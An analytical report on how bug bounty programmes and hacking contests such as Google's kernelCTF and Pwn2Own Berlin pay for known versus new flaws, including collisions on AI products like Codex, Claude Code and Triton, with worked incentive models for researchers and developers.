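Google now seems to pay the reward in two parts, which the older rules don't mention. On the public page *Add kernelCTF CVE-2026-23274_cos* (pjwhatforlunch, 2026), an organiser told the contestants that he needed to verify their exploit before paying "the first half of the reward". The exploit still had to be public before that first payment. The contestants opened the page on 22 March 2026 for a flaw that Nebusec dates to the same month, so they evidently didn't wait the recommended 30 days.

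Most bounty programmes pay before the fix is finished, but under this procedure Ana gets nothing until the patch exists, so she has a reason to help write it. According to slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, contestants with a zero-day should steal the flag, fix the bug in the main kernel, wait 30 days, and only then submit the exploit and collect the bounty. Nebusec's team wrote the patch for the flaw it found. This works because outsiders can contribute to Linux, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw in a closed commercial product usually can't speed up the repair.

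### What Google learned from 42 exploits

In June 2023, Google published a review of the first 42 kernel exploits. The programme had paid $1.8 million since 2020, or about $43,000 per exploit if kernel exploits accounted for all of it. In the last year of that period, 60% of the submissions attacked io_uring, a fairly new part of the kernel that speeds up reading and writing data. Google had paid around $1 million for io_uring exploits, and every submission that got past its experimental mitigations used io_uring.

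Google concluded that io_uring was safe only for trusted components and restricted its use in Google products. It also disabled io_uring on kernelCTF's LTS target, moved the contest's focus from GKE to the latest kernel and Google's own mitigations, and began asking contestants to publish their code.

The 60% figure partly reflects where contestants chose to look, because they study each other's entries. In *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, h0mbre describes reading past submissions to learn which parts of the kernel were producing the most bugs, then searching for patches in one of those parts. Once a few people had won money with io_uring, others would naturally have followed them, whether or not it was the weakest part of Linux. But criminals can learn from the same submissions, so Google still had good reason to act on the figure.

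Contestants then moved on to other parts of the kernel. Zer0Con's *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024) counts nearly 40 kernelCTF flags won through nftables, a system for filtering network traffic. Google disabled nftables on the LTS target from Linux 6.6. The flaw that earned $82,000 in 2025 was in the network scheduler, which decides the order in which data leaves the machine. Removing a risky component may just send attackers to the next one, or each removal may make their work harder. The contest results don't show which, because Google doesn't measure how long each exploit took.

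The Zer0Con talk also shows that an exploit of a known flaw can reveal something new, in this case that a patch had not reached users. Developers had fixed the flaw in the main kernel, but for more than eight months nobody had carried the fix over to the stable versions that most people run. An ordinary bounty programme might have rejected the report because the flaw already had a public patch.

### Leaving old flaws open to test a defence

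Google deliberately leaves known flaws in the mitigation target. It kept this target on Linux 6.1.55 while replacing the LTS kernel every few weeks, so the number of published flaws that worked on it kept growing. According to the rules, this gives contestants more chances to show a way around the mitigations. No customer data is at risk, since the machine exists only for the contest.

It would be hard to test a defence with new flaws alone. Suppose Google adds a defence against one type of memory error, and researchers find four new flaws of that type in a year. If nobody defeats the defence, it may work, or the four finders may not have tried to defeat it. With 40 old flaws available, far more people can try, and they can spend their time on the defence instead of looking for a flaw. The same reasoning might apply to testing an AI model's safeguards against known jailbreaks.

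To earn the reward, an exploit must clearly defeat the mitigation. Google pays nothing for the mitigation target if the contestant uses a different type of memory error from the one the mitigation protects against, even if the contestant gets full control of the machine. The exploit also has to work in at least 70% of runs, because one of the defences relies on chance. For example, if that defence placed data in one of 16 locations at random, an exploit that guessed the location would succeed about 6% of the time, and Google would learn only that guesses sometimes succeed by paying for it.

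A successful entry proves that a determined person can beat the defence, but a lack of entries is weaker evidence that the defence works, because contestants might be earning easier money elsewhere. Google's review had found that only io_uring exploits got past its mitigations, so the mitigations might still have held once io_uring was gone. The 2025 zero-day, which exploited the network scheduler, beat the hardened target without io_uring.

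### Why kvmCTF pays only for new flaws

KVM is the part of Linux that lets one physical computer run several virtual machines, and Google Cloud relies on it to keep customers apart. When Google first published rules for a contest called kvmCTF in 2023, it planned to accept exploits of both zero-days and patched flaws. Help Net Security quotes Google as wanting contestants to demonstrate their techniques so that KVM would become harder to exploit, which is almost the same purpose as kernelCTF's. The top reward was $99,999, for escaping from a virtual machine and taking over the host.

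By the time kvmCTF opened, known flaws were no longer eligible. SecurityWeek's *Google Offering $250,000 for Full VM Escape in New KVM Bug Bounty* reported that contestants had to use a zero-day and that the top reward had risen to $250,000. The reward for an exploit that could write anywhere in the host's memory rose from $34,999 to $100,000. The stated goal had also changed to finding and fixing vulnerabilities in KVM.

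If the purpose is to find flaws, a known one is worth little, and Google can spend the money on higher rewards for new ones. But excluding known flaws discards most of the available evidence if Google wants to learn how attacks work and whether defences hold. KVM is also a much smaller target than the whole kernel, so it may have had too few published flaws to support a contest like kernelCTF.

### The race for one paid slot

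kernelCTF has kept a version of the first-reporter rule. For each version of the LTS kernel, only the first submission earns money. In addition, each flaw can earn a reward only once per target, even after Google updates the kernel. To decide whether two exploits use the same flaw, Google looks at the public patch, and if one patch repairs several flaws, it treats them as one. This is easy to check but can be unfair to somebody who found a separate mistake that happened to share a patch. Google makes an exception for new techniques, which can earn a reward even if they use a flaw that someone else has already exploited.

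The limit keeps costs predictable. With a new version every two to four weeks, the LTS target has 13 to 26 paid slots a year, so Google can't owe more than about $1.85 million a year for it. But the limit also means a contestant can finish a working exploit and earn nothing because someone else was slightly faster.

One contestant, h0mbre, found a public patch for a flaw that could still be exploited on one of the COS machines. There seemed to be no hurry, because nobody had claimed the slot and the next release would also be vulnerable. But somebody else took the slot a few hours before h0mbre finished. The exploit might not have qualified anyway. Another contestant had already used the flaw as a zero-day, and h0mbre was unsure how the rules applied.

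Others prepare for the race. In *OtterRoot*, Pinto describes watching changes to the Linux source code for security fixes that had not yet reached users, partly to study how practical this was for attackers and partly to enter kernelCTF. He soon found a fix for a flaw he could exploit. *Clash, Burn, and Exploit*, a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference, mentions "intense competition" and describes the speakers' rush to finish an exploit just before Google removed nftables from the LTS target. Google announces such changes at least a month ahead, which is fair to contestants but also gives them a deadline to race towards.

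For a flaw with a patch, the best strategy is usually to submit quickly, because the next kernel version will probably include the fix. With a zero-day, waiting can earn more. Suppose Ana has a second zero-day exploit worth $51,337, but somebody has just taken the current LTS slot. If she reports the flaw now, developers may fix it before the next version arrives, and she would get nothing from that target. If she waits three weeks and there is a 20% chance that somebody else reports the flaw first, her expected reward is 0.8 × $51,337, or about $41,000. Even if that chance were 90%, she could expect about $5,100.

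Google's seven-day deadline doesn't help here, because it starts only when a contestant submits a flag. Until then, Ana can keep the flaw secret, and users remain exposed. The mitigation target reduces the problem a little, because its kernel rarely changes, so a flaw she reports today may still earn money there next month. It's hard to know how often contestants hold exploits back, because they have little reason to admit it.

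AI tools will probably make the queue longer. Nebusec's team says that its automated system has found more than 300 kernel bugs and helped it win several kernelCTF rewards. Human researchers still find bugs that the best models miss. Chung's *Bad Epoll* describes a 2026 zero-day entry that used a flaw in code where Anthropic's Mythos model had found a different bug. But if many teams can produce a working exploit every week and Google pays for one every two to four weeks, the teams will either go unpaid for most of their exploits or keep them private while they wait.

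Drawing lots doesn't solve this. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes how Jia Jie, a researcher, prepared a Linux exploit for the 2026 TyphoonPwn contest and drew eighth place out of 11. He earned nothing there because the organisers closed the category after three winners. Splitting the reward between entries that arrive at nearly the same time, as Mozilla does with reports, would at least help contestants who lose by a few hours.

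## What did Pwn2Own pay for known flaws in AI products?

Pwn2Own is a live hacking contest where researchers win cash for taking control of up-to-date products. The security company Trend Micro runs it through its Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which also acquires flaws from researchers outside the contest and reports them to the developers. AI products became targets at the Berlin contest in May 2025. Unlike kernelCTF, Pwn2Own is meant for new flaws, but it sometimes pays a reduced amount for known ones.

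The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) rules for the 2026 Berlin contest require flaws that are unknown, unpublished or not yet reported to the vendor or ZDI. If the vendor or ZDI can show that it already knew about a flaw, ZDI may "in its sole discretion" accept the entry for less than the full prize. The example in the rules is a known flaw that the vendor has not yet patched. The rules set no minimum payment, so ZDI could pay nothing.

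Teams that choose the same target draw lots for their order. Each team gets three ten-minute attempts. A team that succeeds must immediately hand over its exploit and a written explanation of every flaw it used. The vendor can then check those flaws against its own records, and ZDI calls a match a collision.

Trend Micro offers the prizes, so a vendor saves no money by falsely claiming that it already knew about a flaw. It might still care how the result looks, but making that claim also means admitting that it left the flaw open.

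### Four known flaws in Triton

Seven teams attacked NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server in 2025. Four succeeded with flaws that NVIDIA knew about but had not patched, according to *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025). Summoning Team and Viettel Cyber Security did so on the first day, FuzzingLabs on the second and FPT NightWolf on the third. Each of the four received $15,000 and 1.5 points towards the title of Master of Pwn, which goes to the contestant with the most points.

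The full prize was $30,000 and 3 points, so the known flaws earned half. Childs reported that Qrious Secure won the full prize on the second day with a chain of four flaws. Three of the four collisions came before Qrious Secure's win and did not reduce its prize. The other two teams, Wiz Research and STAR Labs, could not get their exploits to work in time.

ZDI spent $60,000 on known flaws in Triton and $30,000 on new ones. There seem to have been so many collisions because NVIDIA prepared for the contest. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz write in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that NVIDIA saw that ZDI had chosen Triton and another NVIDIA product, and assigned four engineers to audit both before the event. The engineers found more than 20 flaws and recorded them in a private tracker. This account comes from Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, not NVIDIA. They run FuzzingLabs, which lost half its prize because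 the flaw it submitted was already in the tracker.

If they are right, the contest improved NVIDIA's knowledge of Triton before anyone competed, and NVIDIA had not neglected the flaws for years. ZDI announced the targets on 24 February and FuzzingLabs attacked Triton on 16 May, so NVIDIA could have known about a flaw found in the audit for at most 81 days. The results don't show whether the four teams used the same flaw or four different ones.

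### Nine collisions in 2026

The 2026 contest had many more AI targets. Teams attacked OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop. The targets also included Ollama, which runs models on the user's computer, LiteLLM, which passes requests to models, and NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge, which converts models between file formats. To win, a team had to run its own code on the machine. Jailbreaks counted only if they crossed a security boundary.

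Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, listed three collisions on AI targets on the first day, four on the second and two on the third. The prizes in the table come from the contest rules.

| Day | Target and team | Full prize | Payment | Reason in the daily results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiteLLM, Ikotas Labs | $40,000, 4 points | $8,000, 1.75 points | Flaws previously known |
| 1 | Codex, Doyensec | $40,000, 4 points | $10,000, 2 points | Flaw known to the vendor |
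| 1 | Claude Code, Viettel | $40,000, 4 points | $20,000, 2 points | Flaw known to the vendor |
| 2 | Claude Desktop, Summoning Team | Not in the rules | $10,000, 2 points | Flaw previously known |
| 2 | Megatron Bridge, STARLabs | $20,000, 2 points | $2,500, 1 point | Flaw previously known |
| 2 | Ollama, Out Of Bounds | $40,000, 4 points | $28,000, 3 points | One flaw matched a previous attempt |
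| 2 | LiteLLM, Out Of Bounds | $40,000, 4 points | $17,750, 3.75 points | One flaw matched a previous attempt |
| 3 | Claude Code, Compass Security | $40,000, 4 points | $20,000, 2 points | One flaw matched a previous attempt |
| 3 | Claude Code, Out Of Bounds | $40,000, 4 points | $20,000, 2 points | Flaw previously disclosed |

The nine entries earned $136,250, or about a tenth of the contest's $1,298,250. Some of the $136,250 paid for new flaws, because a few entries combined new flaws with known ones.

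### How big was the discount?

ZDI cut Doyensec's payment for Codex by 75%, partly because another team had already won that target. ZDI pays less for later wins on the same target, even when they use new flaws. In 2026, for example, five teams broke Windows 11 with new flaws and earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500. All five got 3 points. Using a known flaw reduces both the money and the points, while winning later usually reduces only the money.

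Payouts for Codex followed the same pattern. Compass Security won first with a new flaw and received $40,000 and 4 points. Summoning Team and Ikotas Labs later won with new flaws and received $20,000 each, but still 4 points. Doyensec also came after Compass Security, but it used a known flaw and received $10,000 and 2 points. A new flaw would have earned it $20,000, so the discount for the known flaw was 50%.

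The discount on Megatron Bridge was probably 50% too. STARLabs was the fourth team to break it, and a fourth win on Windows earned a quarter of the first prize. If the same rule applied to Megatron Bridge, whose first prize was $20,000, an entirely new attack would have earned STARLabs $5,000. It received $2,500 and half the points. Nobody broke Claude Code with an entirely new attack, so its first prize of $40,000 was still available on the third day, and each of the three collisions on it earned exactly half, or $20,000.

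Entries that mixed new and known flaws earned more. In 2025, a team from the company Theori attacked Red Hat's version of Linux with two flaws, one of them an n-day, and received $15,000 instead of $20,000. Childs reported a similar case on Windows, where a contestant from DEVCORE used two flaws, one of which Microsoft already knew about, and received $11,250. A new attack would probably have earned him $15,000 at that stage. Both got 75%, which fits a simple formula:

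payment = P × (1 − k/2n)

Here P is what an entirely new attack would have earned at that point in the contest, n is the number of flaws in the attack, and k is the number already known. If every flaw is known, k equals n and the team gets half of P.

ZDI has not announced any such formula, and the 2026 payments fit it less well. Out Of Bounds used two flaws against Ollama, one of them known, so the formula gives $30,000 and 3 points. The team got the 3 points but only $28,000. Ikotas Labs received $8,000 for its LiteLLM attack, which is 40% of the $20,000 that a second winner would have earned. The Claude Desktop payment is harder to explain, because the entry earned the same 2 points as the collisions on Claude Code but half the money, even though no other team had attacked Claude Desktop.

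Payouts can also differ from the prize list, which offered $40,000 for NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, though the first winner received $50,000. Half the prize is a reasonable estimate of what ZDI pays for a known flaw, and is close to the 52% that Google's kernelCTF pays for a basic exploit. But a team can't count on half, because ZDI can pay whatever it likes.

Paying a reduced prize for collisions also makes the draw matter less. Suppose two teams bring the same new Codex flaw. The team that draws first gets $40,000, and the other gets $10,000 for a collision in the second round. Before the draw, each team can expect $25,000 on average. If ZDI paid nothing for collisions, that average would fall only to $20,000, but one team would get nothing for the same work.

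### Who already knew?

The word "collision" covers two situations. In the Triton cases, the Codex case and Viettel's attack on Claude Code, the vendor knew about the flaw before the contest. In other cases, an earlier contestant had used the flaw, so the vendor might have learned about it only a day or two before and had no realistic chance to fix it.

Paying the second contestant is like Mozilla's practice of splitting a bounty between near-simultaneous reports. It may be fair, but it has little bearing on whether a company should pay for flaws it has left open for months. The cases where the vendor already knew about the flaw are more relevant to that question. ZDI seems to pay the same in both situations, since Viettel and Compass Security each received $20,000 for Claude Code.

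The published accounts of the attacks on Claude Code also differ. According to the daily results, Anthropic already knew about Viettel's flaw, Compass Security's entry matched a previous attempt, and the flaw that Out Of Bounds used had been "previously disclosed". Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that four teams attacked Claude Code and that two of them used flaws found earlier in the competition. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that ZDI's database already contained both flaws used on the third day.

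These accounts could all be correct. Trend Micro's fourth team is presumably Summoning Team, which attacked Claude Desktop. Trend Micro may have counted only the two collisions on the third day, and left out Viettel's because Anthropic, not another contestant, had found that flaw first. A flaw that a contestant demonstrated on the first day would also have been in ZDI's records by the third. But if Compass Security and Out Of Bounds used the same flaw as Viettel, Anthropic knew about the flaw in all three entries before the contest.

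Trend Micro's article isn't completely reliable on such details. It credits STARLabs with the second successful attack on Cursor, while the daily results credit Compass Security. But Trend Micro may be right that one of the two Ollama flaws was "already known but not patched". The daily results attribute that collision to a previous attempt but list no earlier attempt on Ollama. Alternatively, an earlier contestant may have used the same flaw in a different product that shares code with Ollama.

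### Did the demonstrations lead to faster fixes?

After the contest, ZDI reports to vendors every flaw that contestants demonstrated. Trend Micro says vendors then have 90 days to release a patch before ZDI publishes the technical details. For a flaw that was already known, this deadline could matter more than the prize money, because a ticket in a company's private tracker otherwise has no outside deadline.

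The best evidence on whether paying for known flaws works comes from NVIDIA's Triton. FuzzingLabs demonstrated a known flaw in Triton on 16 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix in September, at least 108 days later. The flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who could send Triton a request execute commands on the machine running it.

NVIDIA fixed at least one of the new flaws in Qrious Secure's attack sooner. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives 3 June as the date of the report to NVIDIA. Vulners, a database of security flaws, links this advisory to CVE-2025-23320. According to Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025), NVIDIA had fixed that flaw in version 25.07 of Triton by 5 August, 81 days after the demonstration.

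So NVIDIA took at least 27 days longer to fix the flaw it had known about first. That flaw may have been harder to repair, or NVIDIA may have given priority to the new ones. Wiz Research, whose own attack on Triton had failed on stage, also published an attack that used CVE-2025-23320, so NVIDIA may have been under pressure from two teams.

The comparison also doesn't show how long the known flaw would have stayed open if FuzzingLabs had never demonstrated it, which might have been a year. NVIDIA could help answer this by publishing when it found and fixed each of the 20 or more flaws from its audit. If it fixed the ones that contestants demonstrated much sooner than the others, that would suggest the demonstrations sped up the fixes. But contestants probably found the most obvious flaws, which NVIDIA might have fixed first anyway.

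Even less information is available about Codex. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) covers Summoning Team's new flaw, which ZDI reported to OpenAI on 2 June 2026. ZDI published the advisory 100 days later, on 10 September, by which time OpenAI had issued an update. ZDI's advisories for the other two winning entries have the same dates. OpenAI may have shipped the fixes earlier, since the advisories show only that they existed by 10 September.

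Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories* lists a fourth Codex flaw from Pwn2Own on 10 September. It could belong to one of the winning entries, or it could be the known flaw that Doyensec used, in which case the fixes for the known and new flaws became public on the same day. The list has no Pwn2Own advisory for Claude Code between late August and mid-November 2026, although ZDI could have published one earlier.

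Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said when it first recorded the flaws behind these collisions. OpenAI knew of at least one unpatched flaw shortly before the contest. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a way to escape the restricted environment in which Codex runs code. ZDI reported the flaw to OpenAI on 24 February and published it on 28 April, 16 days before the contest began. No published source connects this flaw to Doyensec's entry.

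### Flaws that never reached the stage

A contestant gets a discounted prize if the vendor already knows about a flaw, but nothing if the vendor has fixed it, because the attack has to work at the contest. Four weeks before the 2025 contest, the FuzzingLabs team found a flaw in Ollama that let a specially made model file corrupt the program's memory. Two weeks later, when the team had almost finished a working attack, Ollama's developers rewrote a large part of the code and removed the flaw without announcing it, which made users safer but left FuzzingLabs without its entry.

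FuzzingLabs had already tried an ordinary bounty platform, Huntr. In December 2024, it reported there that Ollama could leak users' login tokens, but nobody assessed the report. According to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, another company's AI tool later reproduced their demonstration of the flaw exactly, and that company's submission received the CVE.

In 2026, some researchers could not enter. Trend Micro says it received a record number of submissions and had to be selective. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reported that the contest had run out of room for the first time in its 19 years. Hackread also wrote that ZDI had closed registration early, on 7 May, but 7 May was the closing date in the rules. Notebookcheck reported, without giving a source, that more than 150 researchers were turned away.

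The group xchglabs reportedly had 86 flaws ready, including some in NVIDIA's software and the machine-learning library PyTorch. It decided to report them directly to the companies and post details online. A researcher called ggwhyp showed an attack on Firefox. FuzzingLabs had an attack on Oracle's Autonomous AI Database and also planned to share it outside the contest. The only team that attacked the database on stage failed, so ZDI may have turned away the one entry that would have worked.

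Some of the places went unused because of withdrawals. The daily results list five, including a planned attack on LM Studio, another program for running models locally. Under the rules, a team that withdraws after the contest starts loses half the points its entry was worth but pays no money. Trend Micro declined to guess why so many teams withdrew. Recent updates may have broken some of the attacks.

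The 2026 collisions show that contestants can still be paid for a flaw that the vendor has recorded but not fixed. For such flaws, Hackread was too pessimistic when it warned that reports from the rejected researchers could leave other contestants with no reward. Suppose a contestant has a new Claude Code attack worth $40,000, and a rejected researcher reports the same flaw a week before the contest. The contestant will probably still get $20,000 if Anthropic only opens a ticket, but will get nothing if Anthropic ships a fix that week.

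## How would payment change what researchers report and what developers fix?

There seems to be no study of what happens when a bounty programme starts paying for known flaws. Microsoft and Mozilla have changed their rules on such flaws and could compare reports from before and after, but neither seems to have published a comparison. The best available evidence is simple arithmetic and research on how people respond to bounties in general. The examples in this section use made-up numbers unless a source is named.

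### When is it worth looking for a flaw?

Suppose a programme pays a bounty B for a new flaw and a fraction a of that for a known one. A researcher named Dana expects to spend time worth c to find a flaw, build an exploit and write a report. She thinks there is a probability q that the developer already knows about the flaw. Her expected pay is

(1 − q)B + qaB

Say B is $10,000, c is $4,000 and q is 0.7. If the programme pays nothing for known flaws, Dana can expect 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000, which is less than her time is worth, so she does something else. If the programme pays a quarter of the bounty for known flaws, she can expect another 0.7 × $2,500 = $1,750, for a total of $4,750, so she starts looking.

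She breaks even when her expected pay equals c, which gives

a = (c − (1 − q)B) / qB = ($4,000 − $3,000) / $7,000 ≈ 0.14

So a payment of about $1,430 for a known flaw would be just enough to bring her in.

The answer depends heavily on q, the chance that a real flaw Dana finds is already known. If q were below 0.6, she would look for flaws even if known ones earned nothing. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions, but q would be higher than that because many submissions are worthless and q counts only real flaws. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) cites earlier research that found that less than 25% of submissions on the major platforms were valid. If 35 of every 100 reports were duplicates, 25 were new and valid, and the rest were worthless, q would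 be 35/60, or about 0.58, just below 0.6. This is a rough guess, because the two figures come from different studies that may define a valid report differently.

When many people attack the same product at once, q can be much higher. At Pwn2Own in 2025, four of the five successful attacks on NVIDIA's Triton used known flaws.

AI tools probably raise q, but they also lower c. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by the Internet Governance Project, its Mythos model scanned the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. That is less than $1,000 each, although people still had to check them and few would be worth $10,000. If Dana's cost fell to $800, she would look for flaws even if known ones paid nothing, unless q was above 0.92. As tools improve, developers may therefore have less need to pay for known flaws to attract researchers.

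The developer could also attract Dana by raising the bounty for new flaws to $13,333, since 30% of that is $4,000, or by telling her sooner whether a flaw is known. Suppose she spends $1,000 finding the flaw and $3,000 building the exploit. If she reports the flaw first and the developer answers within a day or two, she builds the exploit only in the 30% of cases where the flaw is new. Her expected cost falls to $1,000 + 0.3 × $3,000 = $1,900, which is less than her expected pay of $3,000. A quick, honest answer about duplicates would therefore attract Dana as well as a known-flaw payment would, and cost the developer much less. It wouldn't help a programme like kernelCTF, whose organisers want exploits even for known flaws.

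### How researchers respond to money

The best data on bounty incentives come from Google. In July 2024, it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened next, using 957 distinct flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, it also covers 367 flaws from two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards.

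After the increase, Google received reports of about 48 flaws a month, up from 35. The average payment per flaw rose by 177%, so each 10% rise in pay went with roughly a 2% rise in the number of flaws reported (an elasticity of 0.21). Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the higher rewards caused the rise in reports. They found no statistically significant jump in the total at the time of the change, and the overall increase disappeared when they left out flaws in Google's cloud products.

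The results for valuable flaws are more convincing. Tier 0 flaws rose from about 1% of the total to about 7%. Flaws from reports that Google's reviewers considered exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, an elasticity of 1.34, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 5.39. The share of flaws in Tier 2 fell by about half, which suggests that researchers moved from middling targets to better-paid ones. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive.

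Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, so their data can't show whether the higher rewards also brought in more reports of known flaws. Their elasticities still allow a rough estimate of how many more new flaws might be reported if developers also paid for known ones. Suppose researchers with lower costs than Dana currently send 100 reports of real flaws, 30 of them new, and the developer pays $300,000. Paying a quarter of the full bounty for each known flaw raises the expected pay per report by 58%. With an elasticity of 0.21, this brings in about 12 more reports, three or four of them describing new flaws, and raises the total bill to $532,000. Each additional new flaw costs about $64,000. With an elasticity of 1.34, each costs about $23,000.

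If the developer raised the bounty for new flaws to $15,833 instead, the expected pay and the total bill would be the same. But researchers would have a stronger reason to look where others had not, so they should find more new flaws for the same money. If a developer only wants to learn about new flaws, then paying for known ones looks like a poor use of its budget.

Asking researchers directly gives a slightly different picture. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bounty hunters to list everything that affected their decisions, had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people. Money and the chance to learn ranked as the most important benefits, and reputation as one of the least. This suggests that public credit, which is all Mysk got from Apple, is a weak substitute for a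 bounty.

The hunters' biggest complaints were about communication, including slow replies and disputes over how programmes graded their reports. A developer could address some of these complaints without paying for known flaws, by replying quickly and showing researchers the earlier record of the flaw. The survey probably over-represented successful hunters, because Akgul and colleagues contacted 586 people who had recently had a report published, and people who gave up after a few unpaid duplicates would be harder to find.

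Older research suggests that such people tend to move on to other programmes. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries in a programme fell over time roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4. At that rate, researchers find about a third as many flaws in the sixteenth week as in the first, and about a fifth as many after a year. Rewards for later flaws were higher on average, but not enough to offset the difficulty of finding them, so researchers switched to newly opened programmes. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* attributes some of this switching to duplicates, because a researcher can spend weeks on a flaw and then earn nothing. Paying for known flaws might keep some people in older programmes longer, but neither study tested that.

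*Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that refusing to pay for duplicates discourages detailed reports, because a careful second report earns nothing even if it is more useful to the developer than a hasty first one. This is plausible, but a developer could solve the problem by paying for whatever the second report adds, as Microsoft sometimes does.

### Would known flaws distract researchers from new ones?

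Suppose Dana can search either a popular login page or an obscure file converter. The login page is easier and would cost her $4,000 to search, but 70% of the flaws she might find there are already known. The converter would cost her $6,000, but only 30% of its flaws are known. The table shows her expected profit from each at different payments for known flaws.

| Share of bounty paid for known flaws | Login page | File converter |
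|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| 25% | $750 | $1,750 |
| 50% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 75% | $4,250 | $3,250 |

The developer would prefer her to search the converter, where she is more than twice as likely to find something new. She searches it as long as known flaws pay less than half the bounty. Above that, she makes more money by confirming what the developer already knows about the login page. The threshold depends on the numbers, but a larger payment for known flaws always makes crowded targets relatively more attractive.

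Gersbach and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose that developers plant a flaw in their software and offer a prize for finding it. Finding the planted flaw has no value to the developer, who already knows about it, but the prize persuades more people to search, and some of them find real flaws.

In one of their examples, the developer invites two researchers, each with a search cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A real flaw exists with 50% probability, and a researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. Finding it is worth 2 to the developer, who has a prize budget of 0.5. If the developer offers the whole budget for the real flaw, each researcher searches only if her cost is below 0.12. If the developer offers some of the budget for an easily found planted flaw, that limit rises to 0.22. The chance that somebody finds the real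 flaw, if it exists, then rises from about 12% to 21%, and the developer's expected gain after paying prizes rises from 0.088 to 0.111.

Planting a flaw helps in this example because the real flaw may not exist and is hard to find, so a prize for it gives people little reason to search. They are much more likely to win a prize for the planted flaw. Gersbach and colleagues show that planting a flaw is useful when the developer's budget is small, when real flaws are likely to exist, or when finding them is very valuable. They also show that one planted flaw is enough, since a single easy one can achieve anything that several could.

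The two examples give different results because they make different assumptions about searching. In the planted-flaw model, a researcher pays one fixed cost and might then find any flaw in the system, so anything that gets her to start searching also helps the developer find new flaws. Dana has to choose where to look, and spending time on the login page leaves her less for the converter. Real searches probably fall somewhere in between. A researcher studying a small inference server may well find both known and new flaws, but someone choosing among a company's hundred products is less likely to.

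A planted flaw also differs from a real known flaw because the developer chooses how hard it is to find, can make it harmless, and removes it after the contest. Encouraging people to search would be a strange reason to leave a dangerous flaw unpatched.

If a developer has a fixed budget, reserving money for later reporters also reduces what it can promise the first. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) compared a single prize with several smaller ones and found that a single prize gives the best chance that somebody finds the flaw, though it isn't always the best choice for the developer once the prize's cost is included.

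### What delay costs the developer

Paying for known flaws might do more good by speeding up repairs, because delay would cost developers money. Suppose a report of a known flaw earns $2,500. Staff have already recorded a flaw, and ten outsiders then report it over 42 days, a rate based on a case with eleven reporters.

If the developer pays for every report, it spends $25,000 in 42 days, or about $595 a day, and keeps paying until users have the fix. If it pays only the first outsider to report the flaw, it spends $2,500 and further delay costs it nothing more. At this rate of reporting, the first report arrives after about four days on average, so any pressure on the developer disappears within the first week or so. If it divides a fixed $2,500 among everyone who reports the flaw, delay costs it nothing more from the start. Each additional report instead reduces every reporter's share,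 so ten reporters would get $250 each.

| Rule | Cost after 42 days | Cost of another 42 days | A lone finder's pay if she reports under ten names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for every report | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 instead of $2,500 |
| Pay only the first outsider | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 either way |
| Divide a fixed sum | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 either way |

Paying for every report is the only one of these rules that keeps up the pressure to patch, but it is also the only one under which a lone finder can make money from fake names. Both happen because each additional report costs the developer $2,500, which goes to whoever sent it. A developer can't keep that pressure without also rewarding fake reports unless it can tell them from real ones.

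Dividing a fixed sum among reporters, as with Mozilla's split bounties, still leaves some temptation to cheat, since a dishonest reporter can take a larger share from honest ones. The developer would have no financial reason to stop her, because it would pay the same total either way.

A charge of $595 a day may not make much difference to a large company. Fixing the flaw a month earlier would save it about $18,000, which might justify taking an engineer off other work for a week or two, but probably not delaying a major release. The bounties may also come out of the security team's budget, in which case the product team that has to write the fix can ignore a flaw for months at no cost to itself. A company that wanted the payments to speed up fixes would have to charge them to the product team.

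### Fake names, friends and leaks

Bounty platforms already have trouble with fake accounts. Bugcrowd has seen people use several accounts to get around bans and to spread out large numbers of poor reports. It responded by banning accounts with ten or more invalid reports and limiting how many reports weaker researchers can have open at once. It also announced identity checks, starting in May, for anyone who submits to its managed bounty programmes. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, researchers have to photograph a physical identity document before they can submit to any paid programme. Each person can verify only one profile and has to renew the check every year.

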